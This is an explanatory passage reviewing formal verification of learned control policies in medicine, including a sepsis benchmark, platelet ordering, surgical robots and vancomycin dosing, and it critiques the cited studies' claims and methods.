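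Cutting an input's connections has the same effect as always setting that input to zero. ICU-Sepsis supplies normalised features, so zero is probably near the average. Pruning the fluid input would then have the same effect as recording a roughly average amount of fluid for every patient.

*Permutation importance* leaves the network intact and shuffles one feature's values among the states, so one patient's age might be paired with another patient's laboratory results. It then records how often the chosen action changes. Because this works state by state, Gross could label each state with its most important feature and use those labels in properties.

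Both methods ranked `input_4hourly` as the most important input. Gross describes it as the total fluid given in the previous four-hour window. Pruning it reduced survival more than pruning any other feature, and permutation ranked it first in 93.4% of states. He concludes that the policy may have learned simply to continue or adjust the last dose, based little on the state of the patient's organs. Such a policy could fail where past doses relate to illness differently than in the training data.

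Gross adds that the probability of reaching a state where this input ranks first is 1.0. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the input ranks first in 93.4% of states and nearly every path will eventually reach one of them. The probability that the input ranks first at *every* step of a patient's stay would have been more informative.

### Is that a fault in the policy?

Some dependence on past doses is medically reasonable. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, deliberately included the last 12 hours of fluid and vasopressor doses in their patient states. They point out that two patients with identical readings may be in very different condition if only one of them has been treated. A normal blood pressure is less reassuring in a patient on large doses than in one who needs no treatment to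 maintain it.

A ranking also doesn't show how much the top input matters. Gross says at one point that the policy relies "almost entirely" on dosing history, but an input can rank first among 47 even if the other 46 together have far more influence. Pruning those 46 and checking the policy again would test the claim. If survival stayed near 0.8751, he would be right. If it fell towards the 0.78 that random choices achieve, the policy must have been using the rest of the patient's record.

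The size of the network is another reason for caution. It has roughly 800,000 weights and only 717 different inputs to learn from, so it could memorise the answers using any features that separate the states well, whether or not those features have medical meaning.

The most serious doubt is whether the input is a *previous* dose at all. ICU-Sepsis follows the AI Clinician's procedure. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020), which replicated that procedure, describes states that include treatments summed over four-hour intervals, and actions based on the total fluid given in each four-hour step. According to Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, the treatments inside each interval form the action for that interval, but in their own experiments they take the action from the following interval.

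If the state and action in ICU-Sepsis come from the same four hours, `input_4hourly` is the dose that the action describes. The clustering would then group together patients who received similar amounts of fluid. Within each cluster, only fluid levels close to the average would have more than 20 records, and the optimal action, ties aside, has to use one of those levels. Any policy that did well on the benchmark would therefore follow the fluid input, regardless of how it was trained. The effect would be weaker but still present if the input came from the previous window, because doctors often continue what they are already doing.

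These descriptions make the overlap likely but don't prove it. Readers could check using the average features and list of admissible actions that Choudhary and colleagues publish for each state. The right remedy depends on the result. Gross suggests retraining the network with a different loss function, the quantity that training minimises, so that it depends less on this one feature. That makes sense if the network has learned to rely too heavily on the feature. But if the benchmark includes the doctors' dose in its description of the patient, retraining would move the network away from the best policy for a flawed model without fixing the model. The right repair would then be to take the action from the next window, as Sun and Tang do.

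Either way, the finding was useful, because the policy had a perfect score and nobody would have looked at this input without the extra analysis. The finding raises a good question about the benchmark more than it identifies a fault in the policy.

### Why train a network when the answer is known?

A table of 717 optimal actions would have performed as well as the network, and a doctor could read it line by line. Gross gives three reasons for training a network anyway.

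He argues that the table works only for the integers in this model, whereas a network that takes 47 clinical features could generalise to new patients. The network will give an answer for any patient, but the model checker examined its choices only at the average feature values of each state, and a real patient almost never matches an average on all 47. The verification therefore doesn't cover generalisation, which is his reason for using a network, and he reports no test of it.

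Gross's next reason is that the induced chain may be small enough to check when the full model is not. This is the best argument for COOL-MC in general, and he presents ICU-Sepsis as a trial run where both calculations are possible and can confirm each other, which they do. However, the training used here could not be repeated on a model too large to solve, because the teacher and the shield both came from the solution. Gross suggests training on a smaller version of the problem and then verifying the policy on the full one. The sepsis study doesn't try that. A policy trained that way could easily fall short of the optimum, so checking it would be much more interesting.

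Finally, a network is suited to explanation methods such as pruning, but a hospital would need those methods mainly because the network had replaced a readable table.

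## What did verifying a blood-bank ordering policy show?

In Gross's March 2026 case study, also titled *COOL-MC*, a network had to learn for itself how many platelets a regional blood bank should order, whereas his sepsis network had copied a policy that the model checker had already found to be optimal. The blood-bank network's policy had a 2.9% chance of a stockout in the period he checked, compared with almost zero for the best possible policy. The real risk to patients may be higher, because the model's definition of a stockout leaves out many shortages.

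Platelets help blood clot, and they expire within about five days. The model is adapted from one by Haijema, van der Wal and van Dijk in *Blood Platelet Production*. Its numbers come from a Dutch blood bank that supplied about 144 pools a week, each with enough platelets for one transfusion. One unit in the model is four pools, and stock is limited to 30 units.

### One Wednesday in the model

Each morning, the state consists of the day of the week and the number of units with one, two, three, four or five days left before they expire. The policy then orders between 0 and 30 units, as long as stock and order together don't exceed 30. The order arrives the next morning, and the bank can't order at weekends. Demand follows a Poisson distribution, a standard way to model counts of independent events, with an average that ranges from 8 units on Wednesdays to 1.75 on Saturdays. The bank issues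 its oldest units first and discards any that expire. The penalty is 5 points for each unit of unmet demand and 1 point for each discarded unit.

If the blood bank starts a Wednesday with 13 units, of which three expire that night, four have four days left and six have five, the policy orders 14 more.

| Wednesday's demand | Units discarded | Units short | Penalty | Thursday's opening stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
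| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 15 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 14 |

In training, the penalty is an average over all possible demands, which comes to about 0.34 points for this Wednesday.

Gross trained the network with PPO on 25,000 simulated runs of up to 200 steps each. He then built the induced Markov chain and found a 2.9% probability that the stock would run out within 200 steps and a 1.05% probability that it would become full. He does not say how many days 200 steps represent, but his encoding uses one step for the order and another for the demand, so they should cover 100 days. He also checked horizons of up to 400 steps, and the risk grew roughly in proportion to time. At that rate, the chance of a stockout in a year would be about 10%.

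### What counts as a stockout

The label "empty" describes the stock after the overnight delivery. In the last row of the table, the bank failed to supply eight pools on Wednesday, but it opened on Thursday with 14 units, so the model records no stockout. Under Gross's rules, ordering even one unit prevents an "empty" label the next morning, so the label can apply only after a day without an order (a Saturday, a Sunday or a weekday when the policy ordered nothing). Patients almost always go without platelets on a day that starts empty, but they can also go without on many other days.

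"Full" is an even weaker measure of waste, although Gross treats it as a sign of potential wastage. Since stock and order together can't exceed 30, the bank can normally become full only after a day with no demand. It could discard units every night and never be full. Gross could have reported expected shortages and discards in units per 100 days, since model checkers can also calculate expected totals and the penalty formula already contains both quantities.

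### How far from the optimum?

The full model is small enough for Storm to solve. The lowest stockout probability any policy can achieve is about 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the lowest probability of a full stock is exactly zero. A stockout is about 90 million times as likely under the learned policy as under the best one.

That comparison is too harsh, because a policy can avoid empty mornings without serving patients well. It could order one unit a day from Monday to Thursday, then fill the stock on Friday. The bank would almost never be "empty", yet it would usually run short on Thursdays and Fridays. A fairer comparison would be with the policy that has the lowest total penalty, but Gross doesn't report that policy's stockout probability. The "three in 10 billion" figure also depends on surges in demand that are too rare for any blood bank to estimate from its records, and the model caps demand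 at 20 units a day.

Even so, 2.9% looks poor beside the results of simple rules, though those were tested under different assumptions about demand and shelf life and so are not directly comparable with Gross's. *Simulation and OR (Operations Research) in Combination for Practical Optimization* (van Dijk, van der Sluis and colleagues, 2005) describes a rule that tops up the stock to a target level for each weekday. On Dutch blood-bank data, the rule cut wastage from 15–20% to below 1% and nearly eliminated shortages. A later test, *Blood platelet production* (2009), put wastage below 0.1% with virtually no shortages. Checking the top-up rule with COOL-MC in the same model as Gross's policy should be fairly easy and would allow a direct comparison.

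Training could leave such a gap because the reward combines shortages and waste into one number. The network's best average reward was −47.13 per run. If this is a plain total over 100 days, it could mean about nine units short and none wasted, or about 47 units wasted and no shortages, a difference that would matter to a blood bank.

Stockouts also barely affect the average penalty. An empty Monday leaves the bank about 6.5 units short, which adds a penalty of about 33 points. This has a 2.9% chance of happening, so stockouts account for only about one point of the average penalty of 47. A policy that eliminated them would score only about 2% better, and random variation between training runs could easily hide that improvement. A developer who looked only at the reward would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

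### Stockouts without warning

A stockout is less dangerous if staff can see it coming. Gross therefore asked how often the stock goes from a comfortable level straight to nothing:

`P=? [ tinv>=5 U<=200 empty ]`

`tinv` is the total stock. The until operator requires at least five units at every step before the stockout, and the resulting probability is 1.5%. Since the total stockout probability is 2.9%, Gross concludes that about half of stockouts come without warning, while the other half follow a gradual decline that gives staff time to act.

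The first half of that conclusion is sound, but the second is too optimistic because the query covers the whole run from the first day. If the stock fell to four units in week 2, recovered, and then dropped from ten to zero in week 9, the query would not count that stockout as sudden. The true share of stockouts with no recent warning is at least half and could be much higher. Adding a variable for the previous day's stock would make it possible to calculate that share.

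Five units is not safe on every day, either. A bank that opens on Sunday with five units has about a 23% chance of opening on Monday with none, since Sunday's demand averages 3.25 units and no order can arrive. A warning on Sunday would help only if staff could arrange an emergency delivery, which the model does not include. Friday is the last chance to order, so a warning level for Friday would be more useful.

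### Replacing orders of 14 with orders of 6

The policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of the states it can reach. Gross replaced each of these orders with an order for 6, rebuilt the chain and checked it again. The stockout probability changed from 2.9% to 2.87%, and the probability of a full stock from 1.05% to 1.03%. He infers that the policy places the 14-unit orders when it already has plenty of stock.

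This may be true, but the test would probably give the same result even if the smaller orders harmed patients. In the Wednesday example with a demand of 15, an order of 14 leaves a 0.02% chance of a shortage on Thursday. An order of 6 raises that chance to 24%. Neither order leaves the bank "empty" on Thursday morning, so the stockout figure would not directly reflect the difference. As in the sepsis study, the share of states doesn't show how often the policy takes the action.

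Gross also used feature pruning to see which inputs affected the stockout probability. Removing the number of units with five days left raised the probability more than elevenfold, to about 33%, while removing the day of the week lowered it slightly. The policy may still depend on the weekday, because the ages of the units in stock also indicate it. Nobody orders at weekends, so on Monday no unit has four or five days left, on Tuesday none has three or four, and so on.

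Pruning the pending order had no effect. Gross suggests that the network had learned not to use this information. A simpler explanation is that the previous order has always arrived by the time the policy makes its next decision.

The exact calculation also showed that the policy never uses seven of the 31 order sizes (Gross gives six in the discussion section). It can order 19 units, but on average the first such order comes after about 400 million steps, which is more than half a million years of daily ordering.

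### State explosion

The number of states grows very quickly as a model gains variables or finer detail, a problem known as *state explosion*. With a limit of 30 units, each a group of four pools, there are 324,632 ways to stock platelets of five different ages. If the model counted single pools instead, the limit would be 120 and the number of ways about 235 million. Van Dijk and colleagues grouped pools in fours for this reason. They report that at full size, each one-week round of their optimisation would have taken on the order of 10¹⁴ calculations.

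Gross's full model has 1,684,220 states and about 20 million transitions. Under the learned policy, the chain for the stockout query has only 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions, because it leaves out the 99.7% of states that the policy never reaches.

How much a policy shrinks the model depends on how much the policy controls. In the sepsis model, all 717 states remained. The 2022 tool paper, *COOL-MC*, gives a larger example in which an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The full model has 1,077,628 states, and the chain under a trained policy still has 1,000,000. That equals the number of ways to place three objects on 100 squares, so random movement can evidently produce every arrangement, whatever the policy does. The chain has only a quarter as many transitions, so a laptop with 8 GB of memory could check it, although the laptop ran out of memory on the full model.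 On a 12 × 12 grid, even the chain was too large. A model of a whole ward could have the same problem, because many patients' conditions change independently of one another.

Verifying a fixed policy also doesn't show how much better another policy could do. Gross could compare 2.9% with the optimum only because the full model was small enough to solve. For a larger blood bank, the same method might produce a figure for the policy but no optimum to compare it with.

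### Random choices and continuous doses

PPO normally trains a network to give each action a probability, and the system then picks an action at random using those probabilities. The platelet study assumes a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so the 2.9% would not apply if a blood bank picked actions at random.

Gross and Spieker tested how misleading this shortcut can be in a climbing game. When they checked a random policy as if it always took its most likely action, the probability of a collision was 0. When they included every action with a probability above zero, it was 1. The check didn't limit the number of steps in the game, so even a small chance of a bad move at each step can make a collision certain. The accurate check took about 22 minutes instead of two and a half. In all their comparisons, the random policy could reach as many states as the full model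 contained, so checking only the policy's actions no longer reduced the number of states. A hospital could avoid the problem by verifying and using a version of the policy that always takes the most likely action.

Continuous doses cause a different problem, because the list of states might never end. Platelet orders are whole numbers, so construction eventually runs out of new states and stops. If a policy could choose any infusion rate, each slightly different dose would lead to a new drug concentration, and so to a new state. Rounding to a few dose levels makes the list finite, but the result then applies only to the rounded policy.

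Other methods group infinitely many states into regions. Bacci and Parker's 2022 method gives each transition between regions a range of probabilities, because a randomized policy may behave differently at different points in the same region. The method therefore bounds the risk instead of calculating it exactly. Gross and Spieker add that such methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

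### Verifying a plan before learning

Another way to limit the number of states is to verify a rough plan first and let the system learn only the details. Mason, Calinescu and colleagues tried this in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (2017), using a simulated assistant for people with dementia. The assistant uses voice prompts to guide a person through washing their hands and calls a caregiver after too many mistakes.

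The researchers wanted the caregiver to visit at least once every four days, so that the person had regular contact, but no more than once a day. Assuming five washes a day, the probability of calling the caregiver during each wash should be between 0.05 and 0.2. They argue that an ordinary reward can't express this range, because RL is designed to maximise a reward, not keep it between two limits.

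Their method has three stages:

1. They built a small model with one state for each stage of the task. For each stage, an *abstract policy* sets how many mistakes the person must have made in total before the assistant gives a prompt there.
2. They generated 10,000 abstract policies at random and checked each one with PRISM. Only 786 kept the probability of a call within the limits. From these, they identified the policies with the best trade-offs between caregiver calls and distress from repeated prompts.
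3. They chose three of those policies and trained a learner under each. The abstract policy decided when the learner could give a prompt, and the learner worked out which voice, volume and tone were most effective.

| Abstract policy | Verified probability of a call | Probability after learning | Distress score after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0004 | 8.31 |
| A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.17 |
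| B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.70 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.38 |

Without an abstract policy, the learner almost never called the caregiver. The reward subtracted 300 for a call and only 1 for a prompt, so the learner gave many more prompts. At five washes a day, the caregiver would have visited about once every 16 months.

Training with the restrictions took 100 million simulated washes instead of one million, because the learner had fewer chances to try different voices. The researchers chose the probabilities of mistakes themselves, and no patients took part.

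The guarantee applies only once learning has reached an optimal policy, because in the small model, the assistant already uses the most effective voice. During learning, less effective prompts could lead to more mistakes and more calls than the verified figure. Mason and colleagues attribute policy C's increase from 0.17 to 0.18 to incomplete learning. That was still within the limit of 0.2, but the same increase would have put a policy verified at 0.195 over the limit.

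## What can be proved about the neural network alone?

Neural-network verification checks only the network's individual decisions, so it does not need a model of the environment. By contrast, the stockout probabilities in the blood-bank study depend on a model of demand, and the handwashing results depend on mistake rates that the researchers chose. Researchers at the University of Verona and their colleagues have applied neural-network verification to two simulated surgical tasks and found faults that ordinary tests had missed.

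*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) writes the property to be proved as P(x) → Q(N(x)), where N is the network, P describes the inputs of interest and Q describes the acceptable outputs. For a sepsis policy, P could be "blood pressure is low" and Q "the vasopressor dose is not zero". The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output breaks Q. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input that satisfies P.

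In Gross's sepsis study, the model checker queried the network only at each state's average readings. A network verifier could also check all patients whose readings are close to each average and show whether a small measurement error would change the dose.

### Passing intervals through a network

Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The simplest way to bound a network's output is to replace each value with an interval, layer by layer from the input. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Multiplying an interval by a weight multiplies both ends, and a negative weight also swaps them. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

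Consider a tiny network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1. Its true output is always 0, but the interval calculation gives a much wider answer:

1. Each of the two neurons has an output between 0 and 1.
2. The weight of −1 turns the second neuron's interval into −1 to 0.
3. The sum therefore lies between −1 and 1.

The output could reach 1 only if x were 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because, as Landers and Doryab explain, it does not track dependencies between values. The bounds are *sound*, meaning they always contain the true output, but they may be too wide to be useful.

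This matters when a network chooses between actions by scoring them. Suppose dose A scores ReLU(x) + 0.2 and dose B scores ReLU(x). Dose A always scores 0.2 higher. But the calculated intervals, 0.2 to 1.2 for A and 0 to 1 for B, overlap, so the calculation cannot rule out B.

### Removing the slack

Splitting the region solves this problem. If the verifier cuts the range of x into six equal pieces, then in the first piece A scores at least 0.2 and B at most 0.167. The other five pieces have the same margin, so the network always chooses A. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Six pieces per input make 36 boxes for two inputs and nearly three trillion for 16. Practical tools therefore split a box only when its bounds are inconclusive.

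Exact solvers instead treat each ReLU as two cases, one for negative inputs and one for the rest. Once a case is fixed for every ReLU, the network is linear, so the solver can simplify x − x to 0. But each neuron can double the number of combinations, and 300 neurons could produce about 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, bounds on the neurons' inputs often rule out one of the two cases for many neurons in advance. In the example, x is never negative, so only one case remains.

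The leading tools combine both ideas. Suppose x can now lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Plain intervals still give −1 to 1 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). A tool can tighten this by enclosing ReLU(x) between two straight lines, such as x/2 below and (x + 1)/2 above. The difference is then at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2, which is 0.5. If that bound is too loose, the tool considers negative and non-negative x separately and gets exactly 0 in both cases. This repeated bounding and splitting is called *branch and bound*.

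### Keeping a surgical arm away from the spine

To remove a tumour from a kidney, a surgeon first has to lift away the fat that covers it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to do this with a simulated da Vinci surgical robot arm. The policy receives eight numbers giving the gripper's state, the positions of the instrument and its target, and the distance between them. At each step, it moves the instrument half a millimetre forwards or backwards along each axis, or keeps it still.

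The researchers defined a safe workspace that excludes hard structures such as the ribs and spine. They reported results for 11 properties, each covering one side of the workspace during either the approach or the lift. To check the properties, they split the input region into boxes and compared the intervals for the action scores.

A conventional verifier reports only whether a property holds everywhere. To measure how badly a policy failed, Pore and colleagues introduced the *violation rate*, the share of the input region, by volume, in which the policy breaks the property. They compared a policy trained without regard to safety with one that lost a point during training whenever the arm left the workspace or touched an organ. The penalty cut the average violation rate from 27.02% to 3.07% and barely affected performance. The average tumour exposure score was 0.41 with the penalty and 0.42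 without it.

That average covers 11 properties. The safer policy had no violations for nine of them, but its violation rate was 9.4% for another and 24.4% for the property covering the side nearest the spine, which is probably the most important one. The paper's claim that the method "provides a safety guarantee" is therefore too strong.

Pore and colleagues also describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This is wrong in general, because the volume of a region does not determine how often the instrument visits it. If the failing 3% lay across the only route to the tumour, every operation would pass through it. The team ran 1,000 simulated operations in which the policy rarely met the failing states, which is reassuring as a test result but is not a proof.

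The intermediate results are a good reason to check the finished network instead of trusting the penalty. Halfway through training, the penalised policy had an average violation rate of 39.31%, higher than with no penalty. Another policy, penalised for only some of the limits, broke one of the others throughout the region checked.

### Three safe policies out of 300

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) used verification to choose among trained policies. In its simulation, the endoscope tip is a capsule with a camera and moves forward at a constant speed. The policy receives the camera image as a 4 × 4 grid of brightness values between 0 and 1. It can steer up, down, left or right, or go straight.

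A nearby wall reflects the camera's light and looks bright, so steering towards a bright area risks perforating the colon. The researchers wrote one property for each direction. For example, if the top row of the grid is between 0.8 and 1 and the rest of the image is at 0.6 or below, the policy must not steer up.

They trained policies with ordinary PPO and with a constrained version meant to keep total contact with the wall below a set limit. They then checked 300 policies from each method with the verifier VeriNet.

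| Property | Ordinary PPO: policies that break it | Constrained PPO: policies that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't steer up towards a bright wall | 300 | 221 |
| Don't steer down towards a bright wall | 246 | 198 |
| Don't steer left towards a bright wall | 80 | 53 |
| Don't steer right towards a bright wall | 167 | 161 |
| **Policies that satisfy all four** | **0** | **3** |

These counts are stricter than violation rates, because a single bad input is enough for a policy to fail. In one case, changing the brightness of one square by 0.18 turned a safe choice into a dangerous one. Navigation tests did not reveal this weakness, since both methods reached the end of all four virtual colons every time.

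A proof about a policy holds regardless of how many other candidates failed, whereas picking the best of 300 would weaken an ordinary test because some candidates pass by luck. One of the three policies also worked in the team's navigation tests, where its path was 8–19% shorter than the colon's centreline.

Corsi and colleagues call the three policies "entirely safe", but the proof covers only the views that the properties describe. As written, the properties seem to exclude an image with a bright top row and a single square at 0.7 elsewhere, as well as an image that is bright all over, which the camera would show when facing a wall head-on. Brightness is only a stand-in for distance, and fluid or different lighting could make it misleading. The researchers planned to study both effects and to experiment with a real robot. Pore's team likewise left tests on synthetic tissue for later, so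 neither study went beyond simulation.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The best evidence comes from an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on the same problems with a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools completed that year's edition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13. The branch-and-bound tool α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026, it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%) by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

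The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Gross's sepsis network is well within that range, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify unless the size of the input region is also known.

| Network | Inputs | Parameters | Region to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | All states within set bounds |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | Part of the state space |
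| Gross's sepsis policy | 47 | About 800,000 | Not yet defined |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | Changes to the pixels of one image |

Verifiers have to check the competition's largest network only on variations of a single picture. For the sepsis network, a clinical property such as "never withhold vasopressor when pressure is low" would leave the other 46 inputs free to vary widely. The competition's problems that cover a whole state space have at most six inputs, so its results don't show that a verifier could check such a property. Checking small regions around each of Gross's average patients looks much more realistic. The surgical policies, with eight and 16 inputs, were already small enough to check in 2021 and 2023.

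Running times are also hard to predict. In one set of 60,000 image-classification problems, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% within 1,000 seconds each, and the unfinished share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network. A hospital could accept a long wait because it would need to repeat the check only when the network or the property changed.

Developers can also make the network easier to verify by using fewer neurons. Mandal and colleagues cut each of the two hidden layers in a spacecraft-docking controller from 256 neurons to 20 and found that this balanced verification time against the network's ability to learn. A dosing policy with few inputs may not need a large network either.

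Verifiers are software and can be wrong. In 2026, the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample, compared with one from the winner. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. These counts may miss errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and may discover that a claimed proof is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample. Running two independent verifiers would be a sensible precaution for a medical device. In the long term, it would be better to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check, as Ladner and colleagues suggest.

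Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the policy rounds its results, so it could choose a different action from the one the verifier calculated when two actions have nearly equal scores. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores would reduce this risk.

### Safe at every step but harmful over time

A policy that always goes straight would satisfy all four colonoscopy properties, because it never steers towards a bright wall. But it would run into the wall at the first sharp bend. The properties forbid certain choices without requiring the policy to avoid a collision.

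Drug doses can cause the same problem by building up. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy never gives more than 5 mg at once. The policy gives 5 mg every four hours, and the patient's body clears 20% of the drug between doses. The amount in the body rises towards 25 mg. If the drug becomes toxic at 20 mg, the eighth dose, 28 hours after the first, takes the patient past that level, although every dose was within the limit.

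To rule this out, a verifier needs to know what each action does to the patient. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Bacci and Parker, uses such knowledge in two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum. Their method uses branch and bound to find which action the network chooses in each part of the input region. It then combines these choices with equations for how the system moves and probabilities for faults, such as an action that fails or happens twice, to calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure within a set number of steps. This requires knowing the system's equations, which exist for some drugs but not for sepsis.

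## Can a dosing policy be proved safe for an unlimited time?

A dosing policy can be proved safe for an unlimited time within a model, if equations describe how the body absorbs and clears the drug. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) present a neural network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. They prove that in a simple model of the body, the drug's concentration never exceeds a chosen limit, however many doses the network gives.

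Sirman and colleagues trained the network by supervised learning, not RL, to copy the doses that a rule-based controller gave simulated patients. The proof would also apply to an RL policy, because it relies on one property of the doses and not on how the network learned to choose them. Sirman and colleagues name a network trained by offline RL as a more relevant use of the method.

Doctors use vancomycin to treat serious infections from bacteria such as MRSA (methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*). Too little fails to cure the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. Sirman and colleagues cite a group of patients in which 31.7% suffered kidney damage from the drug.

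### The peak of a single dose

The proof uses a *one-compartment model*, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume and assumes that it eliminates the drug at a rate proportional to the concentration. After an oral dose D, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the absorption rate, kₑ is the elimination rate and V is the volume.

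The concentration rises while the drug enters the blood faster than the body removes it, and then falls. Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives the time of the peak:

t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ).

At that time, the formula simplifies to

peak = (D/V) × e^(−kₑt*).

D/V is the concentration that would result if the whole dose entered the blood at once. The second factor is always below 1, because the body removes some of the drug while the rest is still arriving.

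Suppose absorption is 1 per hour, elimination is 0.1 per hour and the volume is 50 L. The peak comes after ln(10)/0.9 = 2.56 hours, and the factor is 0.774. A 500 mg dose then adds at most 0.774 × 500/50 = 7.7 mg/L.

### Why the limit holds after every dose

If the limit is 20 mg/L and the patient's blood already contains 8 mg/L, there is room for another 12. The largest safe dose is therefore 12 × 50/0.774, or about 775 mg. In general, the network must satisfy

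c + peak of the dose chosen at c ≤ limit

for every concentration c between zero and the limit. Sirman and colleagues show that this is enough to protect the patient after every later dose too:

1. When the network chooses a dose, the concentration is at or below the limit.
2. All earlier doses have passed their peaks, so what remains of them can only fall.
3. The new dose adds at most its own peak, and the condition keeps the total within the limit.
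4. The concentration is therefore still at or below the limit when the next dose is due, and the same argument applies again.

A condition that each step preserves in this way is called an *invariant*. Step 2 works only if doses are at least t* apart. In the example, a 12-hour interval is easily long enough, but an hourly one would not be, because the previous dose would still be raising the concentration.

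The condition prevents the kind of build-up that occurs when a policy gives 5 mg every four hours regardless of how much drug remains, because the largest permitted dose shrinks as the concentration rises and reaches zero at the limit.

It is also slightly cautious, because it adds the new peak to the full 8 mg/L even though the body clears some of the old drug in the meantime. The true peak after 775 mg would be about 18.3 mg/L. In the model used by Sirman and colleagues, elimination is proportional to concentration, so the contributions of separate doses add up exactly. There is therefore no further margin from adding them separately, although Sirman and colleagues claim one because they think this overestimates the total.

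Other tools for such systems calculate, one step at a time, the range of states the patient could reach, and their approximations get looser at each step. A companion paper, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), reports that such proofs rarely cover more than a few hundred steps. Since vancomycin treatment doesn't continue indefinitely, the main practical benefit of the invariant is that it avoids this accumulating error.

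### Joining a network verifier to a proof assistant

The complete proof shows that the trained network satisfies the condition and that any dosing rule satisfying the condition keeps the concentration within the limit.

Marabou, a neural-network verifier, handles the first half. It accepts only linear conditions and does not model time. The concentration formula is not linear in time, but once the three constants are fixed, the peak is a constant multiplied by the dose. In the example, the condition becomes c + 0.0155 × dose ≤ 20, which Marabou can check.

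The second half needs calculus and induction, so the researchers wrote it in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The roughly 1,200-line proof treats the network as an unknown function that satisfies the condition, so Rocq never has to process the network's weights.

Vehicle, a language for writing specifications of neural networks, links the two halves of the proof. The researchers write the condition once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for Marabou and definitions for Rocq. It also converts between clinical units and the rescaled numbers that the network uses. A mistake in that conversion could leave the two halves proving different things. Daggitt and colleagues know of only one earlier attempt to combine proofs in this way, and its researchers joined the halves on paper.

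Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without checking it. A bug in Marabou or Vehicle could therefore invalidate the whole proof, as Sirman and colleagues acknowledge. Daggitt and colleagues want network verifiers to supply proofs that a proof assistant can check. A checker for Marabou's proofs exists in Imandra, another proof assistant, but they have not yet connected it to Vehicle.

### Small print in the proof

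Marabou can't handle the type of inequality this condition needs, so the researchers split the condition in two. If the total is at most 99% of the limit, it must stay strictly below the limit after the next dose. If the total is in the top 1%, the network must output a dose below a tiny threshold, which the researchers treat as zero in the proof. But the network's output is always slightly above zero, so the software around it would have to round these tiny doses down to zero.

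The exponentials in the peak formula are generally irrational, so Vehicle replaces each with a decimal slightly above or below it. Choosing the wrong side would underestimate the peak. *Vancomycert* gets this backwards in its explanation, which states that when kₑ is smaller than kₐ, the fraction at the front of the concentration formula and the bracket after it are both negative, when both are positive. The specification in the paper's appendix handles the cases correctly, so the error doesn't affect the verified result. With Daggitt and colleagues' published numbers, following the text would have put the peak about 0.1% too low.

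A gap in the main theorem is more serious. Its total includes only the doses given by the network, not any drug already in the blood at the start. In the example, 12 hours after the 775 mg dose, 5.2 mg/L remains from that dose and 2.4 mg/L from the original 8 mg/L. Under the theorem, only the 5.2 mg/L would count towards the limit on the next dose. A dose of about 957 mg would therefore be allowed, which would raise the true concentration to 20.8 mg/L.

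A controller that measured the actual 7.6 mg/L would avoid this error, and adding a term to the theorem for the vancomycin already in the blood at the start should fix it. As printed, though, the theorem fully covers only patients who start with no vancomycin in their blood.

### Which network and which patients?

The network takes five inputs: concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons, and about 9,000 parameters. The training data came from 50 simulated patients treated every 12 hours for 24 days, or roughly 2,400 examples. Sirman and colleagues do not report how long the verification took. They also did not evaluate how well the network treats infections, since they only wanted to show that a network could satisfy the condition.

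The check covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature between 36.5 and 40 °C and between 7,500 and 20,000 white blood cells per microlitre. Many healthy people have fewer than 7,500, so a patient who recovers could fall outside the verified region. The training simulation avoided this problem by forcing values to stay within set limits.

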